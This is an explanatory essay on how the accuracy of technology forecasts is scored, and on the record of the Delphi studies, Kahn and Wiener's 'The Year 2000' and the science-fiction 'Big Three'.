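# Has forecasting of emerging technologies improved since the 1950s?

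## How the accuracy of a technology forecast is measured

Technology forecasting means predicting which inventions will arrive and when, how well they will perform and how fast they will spread. This is close to the definition in the US National Research Council's report *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The report dates the practice as an organised discipline to the years after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Expert panels, government agencies, futurists and, more recently, contestants in forecasting tournaments have since made thousands of predictions. Many have now come due, so we can check whether forecasters have improved.

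Whether forecasting has improved matters for artificial intelligence because companies and governments plan around forecasts of when AI will match human experts, how quickly employers will adopt it and what it will do to jobs. Most of those forecasts can't be scored yet because they haven't come due, so the available evidence is the record of earlier forecasts about computers, spacecraft, medicines and AI itself. If forecasters used to miss by decades and no longer do, current dates for AI deserve some trust, but if the methods changed and the errors stayed as large, planners should prepare for a wide range of dates.

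The National Research Council argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to decisions with better outcomes than people would have reached without it, even if it turns out to be inaccurate. This standard is sensible for a planner but very hard to apply to past forecasts, because nobody can observe the decisions people would have made without them. Accuracy is easier to check, though the result depends on several choices the scorer makes.

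### Feasibility, arrival, adoption and effects

A forecast can concern whether a technology will work, when it will arrive, how widely people will use it, or what effects it will have. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), an audit of several hundred old predictions, uses flying cars to distinguish existence from widespread use. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because developers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by that year failed.

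Old lists of predictions often mix forecasts of feasibility, adoption and effects. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, gives experts' predicted dates for future developments. One item was the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes. Another was the widespread use of simple teaching machines, which concerns adoption. A third was office automation that would displace 25% of the work force, which is an effect.

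Forecasts of a technology's adoption take more evidence to settle than forecasts of its feasibility, and forecasts of its effects take the most. One working example shows that a technology is feasible. Settling a forecast of adoption requires a count of users and a threshold. Settling a forecast of an effect also requires a judgement about causes. If a quarter of office workers lose their jobs, for example, the scorer still has to decide how many lost them to automation. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as impossible to verify. An audit that follows this rule can measure how well people foresaw the size of the economy, but not how well they foresaw a particular technology's effect on it.

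The same ambiguity affects forecasts about AI. A prediction that AI will replace translators by 2030 could be judged by laboratory tests, by what publishers buy or by employment statistics, and the date of replacement would probably differ depending on the measure.

### Hit rates, tolerance windows and timing errors

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. Someone who made 40 forecasts and got 12 right has a hit rate of 30%.

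Events seldom happen in exactly the predicted year, so a scorer needs a tolerance window, a limit on how far off the predicted date can be for the forecast to still count as a success. Mullins set the limit at plus or minus 30% of the forecast's horizon, which is the time from when the forecast was made to the date it predicted. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. When a forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins used that range instead.

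With a window of this kind, a forecast counts as wrong if the technology arrives too early or too late. The 1964 RAND study predicted that by 1984 a universal satellite relay system would improve communication. The Intelsat satellite network achieved global coverage in 1969. Mullins's window ran from 1978 to 1990, so the audit recorded a failure, even though the study's description of 1984 was true.

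Timing error measures how far off a forecast was and in which direction, which a simple hit-or-miss score does not. The signed error is the year the event happened minus the predicted year. If a forecaster predicts that a technology will emerge in 1990 and it emerges in 1987, the signed error is −3 years. A positive error means that the event came later than predicted and the forecaster was too optimistic. The absolute error drops the sign, so in this example it is 3 years. The mean signed error measures bias, while the mean absolute error measures precision. A forecaster who is ten years too early as often as ten years too late has a mean signed error of zero and a mean absolute error of ten years.

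The following invented record, of five forecasts all made in 1990, shows how the measures interact.

| Forecast | Predicted year | Actual year | 30% window | Hit? | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 1998 | 1997–2003 | Yes | −2 | 2 |
| B | 2000 | 2006 | 1997–2003 | No | +6 | 6 |
| C | 2010 | 2006 | 2004–2016 | Yes | −4 | 4 |
| D | 2010 | Not by 2026 | 2004–2016 | No | None | None |
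| E | 2020 | 2012 | 2011–2029 | Yes | −8 | 8 |

The hit rate is 60%, the mean signed error is −2 years and the mean absolute error is 5 years. Forecast E is off by eight years and counts as a hit, while B is off by six years and counts as a miss, because the window grows with the forecast's horizon. None of the five forecasts would be a hit with a 10% window, and four would be with a 60% window.

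A more serious problem is that average timing errors leave out events that have not happened, such as the one in forecast D, because those events have no timing error yet. Mullins's audit leaves them out too. Suppose D happens in 2040. Its error is +30 years, so the mean absolute error doubles to 10 and the mean signed error moves from −2 to +4.4, which makes a forecaster who had looked slightly too cautious look too optimistic. Average timing errors therefore tend to make forecasts look more accurate than they are when some of the predicted events have not happened, and they should always appear next to the number of those events.

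### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Hit rates also depend on what people choose to predict. Imagine two forecasters who make 50 predictions each. The first predicts that long-running trends will continue, such as computers getting faster and life expectancy rising, and 40 predictions come true, a hit rate of 80%. The second predicts the dates of things that nobody has done before, and 20 come true, a hit rate of 40%. Judged by hit rate alone, the first forecaster is twice as good, even though the second made harder predictions.

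Each set of forecasts can be compared with a baseline, a simple rival forecast that takes no special skill. The rule "whatever has been rising will go on rising" gets 45 right in the first set, five more than the forecaster. Picking dates at random gets 5 right in the second set, where the forecaster got 20. Only the second forecaster has shown any skill, despite having the lower hit rate. Measuring exactly how much better one forecaster is than the other would require both to answer the same questions, and here the questions differ.

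In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) suggests judging technology forecasts against either a straight-line continuation of the past trend, where the data exist, or a poll of broadly educated people taken at the time of the original forecast. Few old studies have either baseline, and researchers cannot run the poll retrospectively.

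Mullins used random guessing instead, assuming that an event is equally likely to happen in any one of 59 years. With a 30% window, a forecast with a horizon of *t* years covers 1 + 2 × 0.3 × *t* years. A ten-year forecast covers 7 of the 59, so a guess succeeds 12% of the time. A thirty-year forecast covers 19, so a guess succeeds 32% of the time. The average success rate over horizons from 1 to 36 years is 21%. It falls to 8% with a 10% window and rises to 33% with a 50% window, so a hit rate of 30% would be well above chance with the narrower window and slightly below it with the wider one.

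Muehlhauser, who commissioned the audit, did not find this baseline convincing. One weakness is that the calculation assumes the event happens at some point in the 59 years. A permanent base on the Moon, which the 1964 study forecast for 1984, was not built in that time. A random guesser would do worse than 21% on a list full of such items, and much better on a list of trends already under way.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

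The forecasts described so far state only that something will happen. But forecasters are usually more confident about some things than others, and a hit rate doesn't reflect this. As Muehlhauser points out, being right half the time should be judged differently if the forecaster claimed 90% confidence than if they claimed 50%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts in this way. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The same check works for dates: if a panel names the year by which each of many developments has an even chance of arriving, about half of them should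 have arrived by their named years.

Good calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. Anyone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

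BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A perfect record scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2. *Calibration in Context* (2026) explains that the general formula adds up a separate score for every possible outcome, so with two outcomes, such as rain and no rain, the same error is counted twice. Anyone who compares scores from different studies has to check which scale each study uses.

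Brier wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to play the system by announcing something they did not believe. The algebra shows why this one works. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is smallest when p equals q, and the second does not depend on the announced probability. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Announcing 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters can get the best expected score only by announcing the probability they believe.

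*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard way to split the Brier score into parts, as miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separated events that happened often from events that happened rarely. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were. If five of ten questions come out "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% for five of the questions, of which four come out "yes", and 20% for the other five, of which one does. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, and the 0.09 difference is all resolution. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats the uncertainty part, here 0.25, as the score that a useful forecast should beat.

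Brier compared actual forecasts with constant baseline forecasts for ten occasions, on three of which it rained. On his scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, even though choosing that figure required hindsight. A constant 20%, which a forecaster might have taken from climate records, would have scored 0.44.

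Most old technology forecasts did not include probabilities, so auditors cannot compute Brier scores for them. When a forecast did give a probability, Mullins counted 60% or above as "will happen" and 40% or below as "will not happen", and excluded anything in between. Forecasts of 60% and 99% were therefore scored the same way.

### Resolution criteria and vague forecasts

Every measure above depends on being able to tell whether the forecast event happened. Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding that. They matter most when a forecast contains words like "widespread" or "reliable". Muehlhauser lists imprecise wording first among seven obstacles to learning from old forecasts. He contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which a measurement can settle, with a less precise one from the 1964 RAND study, which gave dates of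 1971 to 1991 for the operation of "a central data storage facility with wide access" for retrieving information.

Muehlhauser asks whether "wide access" in the panel's forecast means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. If thousands are enough, the computer networks of the 1970s fulfilled the forecast near the start of its date range. If it takes millions, the growth of the internet fulfilled it around 1990, close to the end. If it takes billions, the event did not happen until the twenty-first century and the forecast failed. A strict reader could also object that the internet is not a central facility, in which case the event may never have happened. Research into the history of computing cannot settle which reading is right, because the dispute is about what the panel meant.

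Each expert in Gordon and Helmer's study gave the year by which they thought a development had an even chance of happening. The ranges in the charts cover the middle half of these answers, so a quarter of the panel gave an earlier year and a quarter a later one. The range of 1971 to 1991 therefore shows how much the experts' estimates differed, and should not be read as a prediction that the facility would come into use between those years.

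Retrospective scoring judges forecasts after the fact, usually without rules set when the forecasts were made, and it can produce opposite verdicts on the same prediction. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, counts automated language translators among the 1964 predictions that came true, on the basis that they exist. Mullins's audit scored a translation forecast from the same study on its timing. The forecast date was 1984, and the audit put the arrival in 2009, when Google Translate could handle more than 40 languages, so it recorded a miss of 25 years.

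Auditors can make their interpretations of vague forecasts consistent and visible. Mullins used a fixed dictionary in which "several" meant four to ten, "significant" meant more than 15% and "soon" meant one to five years. Such a dictionary cannot establish what a forecaster originally meant. Researchers also rated how much interpretation each verdict required. Of 435 forecasts, 22% needed none, 37% needed a little, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot.

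A usable version of the data-store forecast might have read: "By 31 December 1991, at least one million people will have retrieved information from a single shared computer system during the previous year, according to its operator's published figures." This version specifies a quantity, a threshold, a deadline and a source. Like any long-range forecast, it would also need to name a person or body to judge the outcome if the original measure disappeared. Some of the forecasts in Mullins's audit concerned Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the forecasts were checked, or gross national product, which had gone out of use.

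## The first Delphi studies, from the 1950s to the 1970s

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The method grew out of work at RAND, where researchers had been looking for better ways to combine expert opinions since the late 1940s. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) reports that one project combined the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which the researchers could check within 24 hours. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with feedback. The name was a joke about the Greek oracle, and Dalkey thought it misleading.

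The method was meant to avoid the faults of committees. Dalkey (1969), in a RAND report also titled *The Delphi Method*, explained that the person who talks most tends to sway a committee, although talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the discussion serves the members' interests instead of helping to solve the problem, and members feel pressure to agree. Gordon adds that people are reluctant to abandon a stated opinion in front of their peers.

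Anonymous questionnaires were meant to limit the influence of dominant speakers, and a summary by the organisers to filter out irrelevant talk. To reduce the pressure to agree, the organisers took the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, as the group's view instead of requiring a unanimous answer.

Even without feedback, a panel's median forecast is always at least as close to the truth as the forecasts of half its members. Suppose the median date for an invention is 1985 and the invention arrives in 1990. At least half the panel said 1985 or earlier, so they were off by at least five years. A planner who cannot tell which expert knows most does better to use the median than to pick an expert at random. Delphi's extra rounds are worthwhile only if they improve on this simple median.

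### How the 1964 study worked

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five worked at RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 came from outside, including six Europeans. The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 members replied in each round.

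In the science panel's first round, for example, the organisers asked members to list inventions and breakthroughs that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. They condensed the replies into 49 items.

In the second round, panel members divided 100% probability for each item among several periods, such as 1965 to 1968, and an option for "later than 2013 or never". From these answers, the organisers calculated the year by which each member gave the item an even chance of happening. They then found the panel's median year and the quartiles, which mark the ends of the middle half of the answers.

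By the third round the organisers judged that the panel roughly agreed on ten items, including reliable weather forecasts, and invited objections to the consensus. They chose 17 of the other 39 items for further questions, reworded some, and asked members whose dates fell outside a stated range to give reasons. In the fourth round members saw the majority view alongside the minority's reasons and could revise their dates again.

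One item concerned when drugs that change a person's personality would be in popular use. The median answer was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, although the panel had by then read a minority's argument that research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays. The middle half of the answers narrowed from 1984–2050 to 1980–2000.

The median moved by 67 years in a few months, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could not tell why. The organisers had changed the wording of the question between rounds, and some panel members had dropped out while others had joined. Gordon and Helmer also conceded that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

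### What the panels forecast and what happened

The table gives nine of the study's dated forecasts. It is a selection, so it cannot yield a hit rate for the whole study.

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 |
| Cheap, simple birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | US regulators had approved a pill in 1960 |
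| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Forecasts improved, but the item set no threshold |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial fusion power station |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| Making rocket propellant on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
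| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Doctors in Paris reported success against an inherited immune deficiency in 2000 |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the globe | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |

The satellite forecast was off by only a year, but it looked just four years ahead and engineers were already building such systems. The birth-control forecast was largely about making an existing product cheaper and more widely available. The forecast about genes was much more impressive, because the panel made it 36 years ahead, before anyone had a method for doing what it predicted. None of the other five forecasts with median dates between 1986 and 2000 has come true yet.

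A median date means only an even chance that the event will happen by then, so even well-calibrated panels would miss some. But the science, automation and space panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident of each development, which was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the median. For example, an event with an even chance by 1984 would have a 90% chance by 2000. Applying the same ratio to the table gives 90% dates of about 2004 for fusion power, 2011 for weather control and lunar propellant, and 2018 for general immunisation. None of the four happened by its 90% date, which suggests that the panels were overconfident as well as too optimistic about these technologies.

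The population panel made the opposite error. Its median forecast was 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's forecasts were well below what the past trend implied. World population was then growing by about 2% a year, and 2% growth from the study's starting figure of 3.1 billion gives roughly 6.5 billion in 2000. That extrapolation would have been off by about a third of a billion, compared with the panel's error of a billion.

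### Three retrospective verdicts

Later reviewers reached very different conclusions about the study as a whole. Gordon, reviewing his own work, lists 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation, weather control, world population and a human landing on Mars. He calls this a cursory review, and he does not take dates into account. His hits include automated translation, artificial organs and "more reliable weather forecasts". The original wording was "reliable", which is a harder standard to meet than an improvement on the forecasts of 1964.

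In RAND's retrospective, Bauman also credits the experts with foreseeing artificial organs, oral contraception and the loss of some jobs to robots. Bauman's list of misses includes the forecast that world population would be 8 billion by 2100, a figure nearly reached by 2020, and the control of gravity. But the panel's median date for controlling gravity was in the second half of the twenty-first century, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Bauman does not count how many forecasts were right or wrong.

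The result was far worse in the 2018 audit. Mullins could check roughly 60 of the study's forecasts, and fewer than one in five fell within the 30% window, slightly below the audit's 21% baseline for random guessing.

The audit's score probably understates what the panels knew. The 1984 date behind the failed satellite forecast comes from a chapter in which Gordon and Helmer summarised what the world would look like that year. The space panel itself had forecast 1968 and missed by only one year. Mullins considered only horizons of ten years or more, so the panel's four-year forecast could not have counted as a success.

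Even so, the audit is a better guide than Gordon's list for anyone who needs to know when a technology will arrive. The panels named many things that people eventually built, but that is a much weaker achievement than predicting when they would arrive, especially when a list is long and its items are loosely worded. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable. They hoped to reduce surprises and to replace unspoken guesses with opinions that experts had discussed and explained.

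### Whether convergence brought accuracy

The rounds brought opinions closer together. When the 1964 study repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. This narrowing could have come from better reasoning or from members giving way to the majority. RAND researchers would have had to wait decades to check the forecasts, so they turned to questions they could check straight away.

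Dalkey ran a series of experiments in 1968, mainly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, came from almanacs and similar reference books. The students did not know the answers but could make a reasoned estimate. In the basic test, a group answered, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and answered again. The group's median became more accurate in 89 cases, stayed the same in 80 and became less accurate in 51. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved, which is more than chance would explain.

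Answering a second time did not by itself produce this gain. In each of two tests, students answered 20 questions again without seeing the group's figures. Across both tests, the group's answers improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16.

Dalkey found a partial explanation: people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who revised them. Suppose the true figure is 100, half the group averages 110 and keeps its answers, and the other half averages 160. The overall average is 135. If the second half moves to 135 after seeing the feedback, the overall average falls to 122.5, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything about the subject. The effect depends on the better-informed members keeping their answers, and it fails when the confident members are wrong.

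The experiments also compared Delphi with discussion. In one, ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, and each group answered half of the 20 questions face to face and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were closer on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment also favored questionnaires, but less clearly. Dalkey also cited a study by Robert Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate than groups using whatever methods they liked on 13 of the indices, and less accurate on two.

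Dalkey tested the value of dissenters' reasons, which Gordon and Helmer regarded as the main protection against a mistaken majority. He asked some students to explain answers that fell outside the middle half of their group's answers, and then circulated the explanations. The group became no more accurate than a similar group that received only the figures. The students were sharing opinions, so the test does not rule out a benefit when experts have new facts to share.

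Dalkey also found that groups whose first answers lay close together were, on average, more accurate than groups whose answers were scattered. Agreement became a worse guide to accuracy after feedback, because the students moved strongly towards the median but only weakly towards the true answer, so the spread shrank by more than the error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

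Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, repeated the test with real forecasts. They divided 151 students into eight groups and asked them to predict economic, political and population figures up to about six months ahead. The researchers could later settle 32 of the 40 questions. After feedback, 45 group answers improved, 69 stayed the same and 14 got worse, a better ratio of gains to losses than in the almanac experiments.

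The gains were small, however. Dalkey and Brown measured error as

E = |ln(group median / true value)|,

so an error of 1 means that the group was too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7. For groups that gave a single estimate per question, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96. In other words, they went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.7 to being wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Meanwhile the answers bunched together much more tightly. On 29 of the 32 questions the error grew relative to the spread of the answers, typically by a factor of 1.8.

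Convergence therefore made the forecasts slightly more accurate, but it increased their apparent accuracy much more. A planner who treated the narrower range as a measure of the remaining uncertainty would have been misled. The experiments cannot show how large this effect is for expert forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead, because the subjects were students and the longest horizon was about half a year. But they give no reason to think that the narrowing in the 1964 study came mainly from better knowledge of the future.

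### Sackman's attack and the panel of 1969

By the early 1970s, companies, universities and governments had run hundreds of Delphi studies. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman 1974), a RAND report for the US Air Force, examined about 150 of them and recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had validated it.

Sackman judged Delphi by the professional standards that psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments. Organisers chose experts without clear or repeatable rules, and experts' opinions were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople. The questions were often vague and encouraged snap judgements on complex issues. Sackman described the resulting agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The most damaging criticism was that organisers seldom tied their questions to outcomes that anyone could check independently,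 so nobody knew how accurate the forecasts were.

The evidence supports much of Sackman's criticism. Gordon and Helmer had already admitted to vague questions and uneven expertise, and Dalkey's experiments had shown that panel members' answers converged more than their accuracy improved. But Sackman's recommendation went further than the evidence. He did not compare Delphi with rival forecasting methods, and he described the unreliability of most Delphi results as "suggested, but not proven". Gordon and Helmer had argued ten years earlier that vague questions, doubtful expertise and hidden bias affect ordinary uses of expert advice at least as badly. Better questionnaire design would make a Delphi survey a more reliable record of opinion, but it would not give panel members knowledge they lacked.

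O'Brien's review of the method's origins and development describes two replies to Sackman's critique. Helmer rejected it completely, but accepted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and that the collection of expert judgement needed much more research. Twiss thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that RAND's decision to publish them gave them some credibility. As O'Brien reports them, neither reply included a record of long-range Delphi forecasts that had come true. The argument about experiments also continued, and *Delphi: A Reevaluation of Research and Theory* (1991) found methodological problems in the laboratory tests.

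Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions in light of what had happened since. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Disappointed participants may be harsh judges of their own work, and eight years is too short to settle the longest-range forecasts. Still, the failed technology forecasts of 1964 were also too optimistic, and in both cases the experts had reached their dates through the same process of feedback and revision.

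## Futurists' predictions from Asimov to Kurzweil

Delphi organisers combined the answers of dozens of experts, but many of the best-known forecasts of the 1960s came from individual writers and small teams. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew together five years of work at the Hudson Institute. Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had started out at RAND, had co-founded the institute in 1961. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. All 100 share that deadline, so later researchers could score them without working out when each was due.

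### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, put the list to eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how the scoring worked. Each judge rated the forecasts independently on a five-point scale:

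1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 met that standard. These were the four best and the four worst forecasts.

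| Best-rated forecasts | Worst-rated forecasts |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many different uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

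With averaging, a forecast can fail even when almost every judge thinks it came true. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. A forecast can also pass when half the panel thinks it hasn't happened, since four votes of "Bingo" and four of "Not Yet" average exactly 2. Muehlhauser points out that averaging ranked categories is technically improper, but he doubts that it changed the overall result much.

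Two other people have scored the same list. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. Hines already knew Albright's result, so this isn't an independent check. *Annals of Inane Predictions* (2015), a post on the blog Power Line, puts the share at about a third, but its writer had lost the full analysis. The best-supported hit rate is a little under half.

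Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and accuracy varied widely among them. The judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, but half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. Kahn and Wiener expected personal pagers and perhaps pocket telephones, but also personal flying platforms and programmed dreams.

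Albright attributes the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was becoming steadily more capable and cheaper, and continued to do so for the rest of the century. Greater capability made more complex applications possible. Lower costs let more people experiment, and what they learned helped to keep the trend going. A forecaster could therefore predict cheap worldwide communication without knowing which inventions would deliver it, whereas no similar trend was making human hibernation more feasible.

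*Technological predictions*, an informal review of forecasts from 1903 to 1970, describes the same pattern, in which most forecasts made after 1950 failed, except those about communications. Albright's explanation is plausible, but he arrived at it after seeing the results, and it rests on one field where forecasts did unusually well. Cost trends also did little to help Kahn and Wiener predict the form that computing would take. They pictured people using terminals connected to a large central computer, and missed the personal computer.

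A forecaster's overall hit rate depends heavily on the mix of subjects. If a forecaster gets 80% of computing predictions right and 35% of the others, the overall hit rate is 44% when 20 out of 100 predictions are about computing. It rises to 57.5% when 50 are, although the forecaster is no more skilful.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

A hit rate of 45% would be respectable for a list of long shots, but Kahn and Wiener had called these innovations very likely. Suppose they gave each one a 90% chance. The 45 successes score 0.01 each and the 55 failures score 0.81 each, so the Brier score is

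(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.45.

A forecast of 45% for every item would have scored 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. A forecast of 50% for every item would also have scored 0.25, without the hindsight needed to choose 45%. The extra 0.20 in Kahn and Wiener's score comes entirely from miscalibration and is the square of the gap between 90% and 45%.

They may not have meant 90%. They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and added: "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." They may have meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, or that 90 to 95 of them had a great likelihood of arriving. Muehlhauser suggests that "a great likelihood" could mean anything from 65% to 90%.

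Muehlhauser leans towards the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 innovations, which Kahn and Wiener considered substantially less likely and described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 innovations must have had a chance above 83%. But the probabilities on the two lists could have overlapped slightly, so the argument is only suggestive.

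If Kahn and Wiener meant that each item was 83% likely, their Brier score is 0.39. If they meant 65%, it is 0.29, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. Muehlhauser compares their record with research on untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions, who are right 70% to 80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. If Kahn and Wiener meant 90%, they did far worse than that.

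Kahn and Wiener wrote in their introduction that the book is not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover the broad scenarios that fill most of the book. The disclaimer is hard to apply to their list, because they labeled it "very likely" and gave it a deadline.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kahn and Wiener were professionals backed by a research institute. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they are not specialist forecasters and did not become famous by guessing right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, usually called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and in 2022 commissioned Arb Research, a small research group, to score their predictions.

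The researchers gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored the fiction. They searched the files with software and by hand, and contractors helped judge the predictions as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer estimates that the work took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. Spicer later had a language model re-score a few of the Asimov predictions.

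The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky's hit rates leave out ambiguous cases, which the last column counts as misses.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate with them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
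| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In Arb's own account, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) calls the results neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky calls them "fine". Karnofsky rounds the hit rates to about half for Asimov and Clarke and about 35% for Heinlein, and he finds Asimov's record the most impressive because so many of his correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. He also predicted that people would read documents and books on their telephone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

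Clarke foresaw in 1964 that satellites would let someone do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about the common cold, saying in one place that scientists would still be looking for a cure and in another that they would conquer it.

A hit rate means little without a baseline, and Karnofsky acknowledges that he has none. Arb instead rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 was already generally known, a 2 was the expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but followed a trend, a 4 went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 was "prescient", with no trend to base it on. Among the clear cases rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17.

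Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on these difficult predictions than on the easier ones, where their hit rates were 42% and 45%. If the ratings measured difficulty well, the harder predictions should have failed more often. The raters knew the outcomes, and "prescient" describes a prediction that came true, so hindsight may have led them to rate successful predictions as more difficult. Heinlein did worse on the difficult predictions, and the numbers are small, so these results are a reason to treat the ratings with caution but do not prove bias. Ratings from people who did not know the outcomes would be more convincing, though such people would be hard to find.

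Only 18 of the 389 clear cases were difficult predictions about technology alone with a definite date. Of these 18, Asimov got five of his six right, Clarke got six of eleven right, and Heinlein got his only one wrong.

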